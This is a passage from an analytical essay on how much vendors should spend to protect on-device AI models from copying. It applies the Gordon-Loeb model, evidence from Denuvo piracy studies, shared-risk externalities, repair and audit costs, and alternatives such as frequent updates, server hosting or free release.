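Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37% was a general limit. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) showed that it was not. One of its examples meets all the original assumptions and has a best spend of up to 50% of the expected loss. Another relaxes a minor mathematical condition, and its best spend comes arbitrarily close to 100%. In these examples a fixed sum removes nearly all the risk, and each dollar up to that sum reduces the risk by almost as much as the one before.

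Willemson also points out that there is no reason to expect either of the original families to match a real case. Partitioning a model probably matches neither, because Zhang and colleagues found that the TEE may have to do most of the calculation before the protection is complete. A developer who stops spending because the early returns look poor might stop too soon.

Fixed costs matter more in practice. The original result assumes there are none, but preparing a model for a TEE takes a lot of engineering before it protects anything. In the $200,000 example, the best spend prevents about $68,400 of expected loss. If the defence also has a set-up cost of $30,000, total spending rises to $51,600, which is 52% of the expected loss without a defence, and the defence is still worth buying. With a set-up cost of $50,000, the vendor should buy nothing, because the total of $71,600 exceeds the loss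 prevented.

Sharing a defence among many models can make it worth paying for, an effect that Gordon and Loeb didn't include in their economic model. For a vendor with 20 models, each with a potential loss of $20,000, it isn't worth spending anything to protect one alone. If a single system protects all 20 equally well, the potential loss is $400,000 and the best spend is about $34,700. This favours protection by phone platforms and large vendors over schemes that each app developer has to build.

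The calculation also assumes that the chance of an attempt stays the same however strong the defence is, but real copiers can give up. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains, and finds that the defender's best level of spending can jump between nothing and everything, and can be as high as the whole potential loss.

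In the gesture example, a copier who isn't worried about a lawsuit saves about $45,000 by copying. A defence that adds $12,000 to the cost of extraction doesn't deter this copier, but one that adds $50,000 does. The owner could therefore reasonably pay a good deal for the stronger defence and nothing for the weaker one. However, the stronger defence has to add $50,000 for each copy, and the added cost may be close to zero if a copier can reuse extraction software written for an earlier model.

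Other assumptions could raise spending. Gordon and Loeb assume the company is neutral about risk, so it treats a certain loss of $50,000 the same as a 5% chance of losing $1 million. A startup with only one valuable model might reasonably pay more than the formula suggests to avoid ruin. Theft attempts may also come in bursts after someone publishes extraction software. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the calculation to attacks that cluster.

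### What copy protection earns for PC games

Computer games are the closest measured comparison. Publishers sell a file that runs on hardware the buyer controls, and many pay for copy protection called Denuvo. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 games with Denuvo that appeared on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. According to TechSpot, Volckmann used the unpredictable timing of cracks to estimate their effect on revenue. The sales figures were also estimates, based on user reviews and player counts, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

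| When someone broke the protection | Estimated loss of revenue |
|---|---|
| In the first week | 20% |
| After six weeks | 5% |
| After twelve weeks | Close to zero |

News reports of the study give different figures for the average loss. Slashdot gives 19%, while *Games*, a report on the German technology site heise, gives an average of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks. Both report that protection is worth most just after release.

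A game that would otherwise earn $10 million loses about $2 million if its protection fails in the first week, and $500,000 if it lasts six weeks. The extra time is worth about $1.5 million to the publisher, less Denuvo's fees. Volckmann sees little reason to keep the protection for more than three months, because games earn so little by then and many players dislike it. According to heise, the study found that neither price nor user ratings predicted which games were cracked sooner, so a publisher can't easily tell how long its protection will last.

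These results show that a defence can pay for itself even if someone eventually breaks it. How far that applies to a model depends on when the model earns its income. A camera effect that is popular for one summer earns its income early, like a game, and Douyin's rival released its copy only seven weeks after the original. If a model brings in steady licence fees for three years, delaying a copier by three months saves the owner only about a twelfth of the loss. For a face check, each month of delay prevents a month of fraud, and the value of the protection doesn't fade after launch.

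The study's percentages don't apply to machine-learning models. Anyone can download a cracked game, so thousands of potential buyers may take it for free, whereas a stolen model is useful mainly to a few companies and fraudsters. Model vendors also sell support and updates, which a copier doesn't get. And all the games in the study had Denuvo, so the study compares protection that failed early with protection that lasted, not protected games with games that never had protection.

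### The missing measurements

No published study appears to measure what vendors have lost to the theft of on-device models. Volckmann could compare game sales before and after a crack because the groups that crack games announce it. A model theft usually has no such date. Sun and colleagues call their estimate of financial losses subjective and suggest that companies with real data on leaks carry out a fuller study.

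The most directly relevant work, a cost comparison by Shafran and colleagues, estimates how much an imitator would save by cloning a model, but includes no data on actual lost sales.

The public debate about cloning has moved to large models on servers. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published evidence of large-scale campaigns by Chinese companies to extract capabilities from their models. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy research group IAPS, describes this evidence and argues that such cloning could weaken the commercial incentive to invest in the most advanced systems. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, replies that policymakers should first ask how much the cloning contributes to the threat. The same question is open for models on phones, where the sums at stake are usually far smaller.

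A vendor could roughly estimate H from its own records, for example by comparing renewals before and after a known leak, or by counting the companies that stopped paying but kept offering the same feature. Even a few such cases would be a better basis for choosing H than the cost of developing the model.

### When someone else bears the loss

The company that could prevent a leak is often not the one that loses money from it. If someone copies a vendor's face-recognition model from a customer's app, the vendor may lose sales and other companies' apps that use the model become easier to fool, but the app's developer may lose very little.

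Suppose the leak would cost the app developer $5,000 and the vendor $200,000. With the illustrative numbers used above, the developer should spend nothing if it counts only its own loss, but the best spend for the two companies together is about $22,000. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) summarises an extension of the Gordon-Loeb model to cases like this. In that extension, counting the harm to others raises the best spend by at most 37% of the expected harm to them, which is $37,000 in this example.

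Shared models make the problem worse. If each of the 81 apps with the same liveness detector had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 56%. A developer who eliminated the risk in one app would lower that only to 55%, but halving the risk in all 81 apps would lower it to 33%.

Vendors can build the protection into the kit, as SenseTime often did. They can also make customers liable for leaks, though that liability is hard to enforce unless each customer's copy is marked differently.

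A vendor that controls the protection may use too much of it, because the vendor gets most of the benefit while the app developer's users put up with a slower camera and shorter battery life. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines safety spending in supply chains where app companies build on another firm's AI, and notes that incentives for AI safety can be structured like those in information security.

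Some companies underspend because they don't know the risk. Of the five companies that replied to Sun and colleagues' warnings, one had not known that its models could leak and another had not understood the consequences. A third assumed that users might obtain some model data but couldn't make practical use of it. Telling such companies about the problem may achieve more than changing their contracts.

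### Costs to users, auditors and repairers

A defence can burden users who have no interest in copying the model. A protected app may answer more slowly or require a newer phone. The harm can be much greater in a medical device. Oesch and colleagues describe chips that erase their keys when they detect tampering, and warn that an attacker could trigger the erasure on purpose and shut down a heart monitor when the patient needs it.

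Features that protect a model could also make a device harder to repair. Makers of programmable chips let designers disable debugging connections, which a repair shop may need to find a fault. If a model works only with a key stored in one chip, replacing that chip could leave the device without a working model unless the device's maker supplies a new key. The maker could avoid this with a procedure for authorising repairs, but it would have to run that procedure for as long as people use the device.

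Encryption also makes it harder for outsiders to check models for flaws. A researcher can download thousands of apps and test the readable models, but testing an encrypted one may take hours of work and raise the legal questions discussed earlier. This matters most for a face check that many companies use, because a flaw in it affects customers of all of them.

Protecting ownership of a model can also interfere with protecting its users. Asokan describes tests that combined ownership marks with differential privacy, which limits what a model reveals about the people in its training data, and with training a model to resist altered inputs. The tests found conflicts, meaning that combining two measures reduced accuracy too much or weakened at least one of them too much. A bank that marks its face-check model to make it easier to trace could therefore also make it easier to fool.

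A vendor that leaves these costs out of its calculation will sometimes buy protection that does more harm than good. The costs are hard to put into the formula, but a maker of medical devices can at least compare the harm from a stolen model with the harm from a monitor that stops working.

### Making a copy worth less

An owner can also reduce H, the potential loss, instead of making extraction harder. Frequent updates do this by making copies out of date. If the vendor replaces a model every T days and a copier needs d days to extract each version, the copier has the current model for this share of the time:

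(T − d) / T

If the developer releases a new model every 90 days, someone who needs two days to copy each one has the current version 98% of the time. Someone who needs 45 days has it half the time, and someone who needs 90 days never has it. Updates are therefore most useful when combined with a defence that slows copying substantially. If the service blocks old versions of the app, updates work better against fraudsters than against rivals, who can keep selling an old model.

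Each new version has to behave differently enough to justify the work of training and testing it. If the vendor has only fine-tuned the model, an image that fools one version may also fool the next. Oesch and colleagues suggest the related approach of putting different models on different devices, so that a copy from one is less useful against the others. They note that independently trained models often share weaknesses, and that the benefit probably shrinks as the attacker captures more devices.

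Protection can be a worse investment when others are making fast progress. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to several periods and finds that an expected shift in technology can lower the optimal amount to spend. A vendor that expects a free model to match its own within a year has at most a year of income to protect, so a defence that takes six months to build may never repay its cost.

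Keeping the model on a server prevents outright copying unless someone breaks into the server. This suits a bank's face check, because a loan application needs a connection anyway and each customer uses the check only occasionally. The bank pays for the computing and must protect the pictures of its customers' faces. A camera effect that processes 30 frames a second would be slow and expensive to run on a server.

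If a model is split between the phone and a server, a copier could probably use a public model to fill in the missing layers, as with partitioning around a TEE. A lender may get more from using the server to check other evidence, such as the applicant's account history, before paying out a loan. A fraudster who had fooled the face check would still have to pass the other checks, so the stolen model would be worth less.

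An owner can also give the model away instead of defending it. This costs little if hardly anyone would have paid for the model, and it saves the cost of the defence. The choice is harder for a model that earns money. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) use Hugging Face data to study companies that publish large general-purpose models, and estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. In their account, companies still publish models because they learn from what outside developers do with them, which improves the next generation and attracts more users.

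The estimates are preliminary, and a small vendor of gesture detectors is unlikely to attract such a following. Free release makes more sense for a company that also sells something that can't be stolen with the model, such as support, hosting or the phone itself. An owner could also charge others to imitate its model instead of trying to stop them. Asokan suggests that deriving new models from existing ones, with the owner's consent, could become a business.

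Releasing a bank's face-check model for free is a poor choice even if the weights have no market value. Fraudsters would no longer have to extract the weights, and the bank and its customers would bear the losses from fraud.
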